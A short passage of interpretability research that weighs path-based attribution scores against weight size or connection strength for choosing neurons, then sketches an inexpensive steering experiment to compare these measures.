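None of these studies compares a path-based score with weight size or connection strength. The nearest substitutes are the pruning experiments, which test what can be removed from a network, and the ablations by Ameisen and colleagues, in which a feature's influence over all paths predicted its effect better than its direct link to the output did. So the experiments give some support for choosing units by their effect on the output rather than by how active they are, but they don't show whether adding up indirect paths picks better units than using weight size or connection strength.

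The comparison would take little compute. The length of each neuron's output vector and its direct effect on a logit can be computed from the weights alone, and the total effect takes one backward pass per prompt. A researcher could take the top 100 neurons in one layer by each measure, add several random sets from the same layer, and steer all of them over the same range of doses on new prompts. Early layers would be the most informative place to start, because direct and total effects differ most there.
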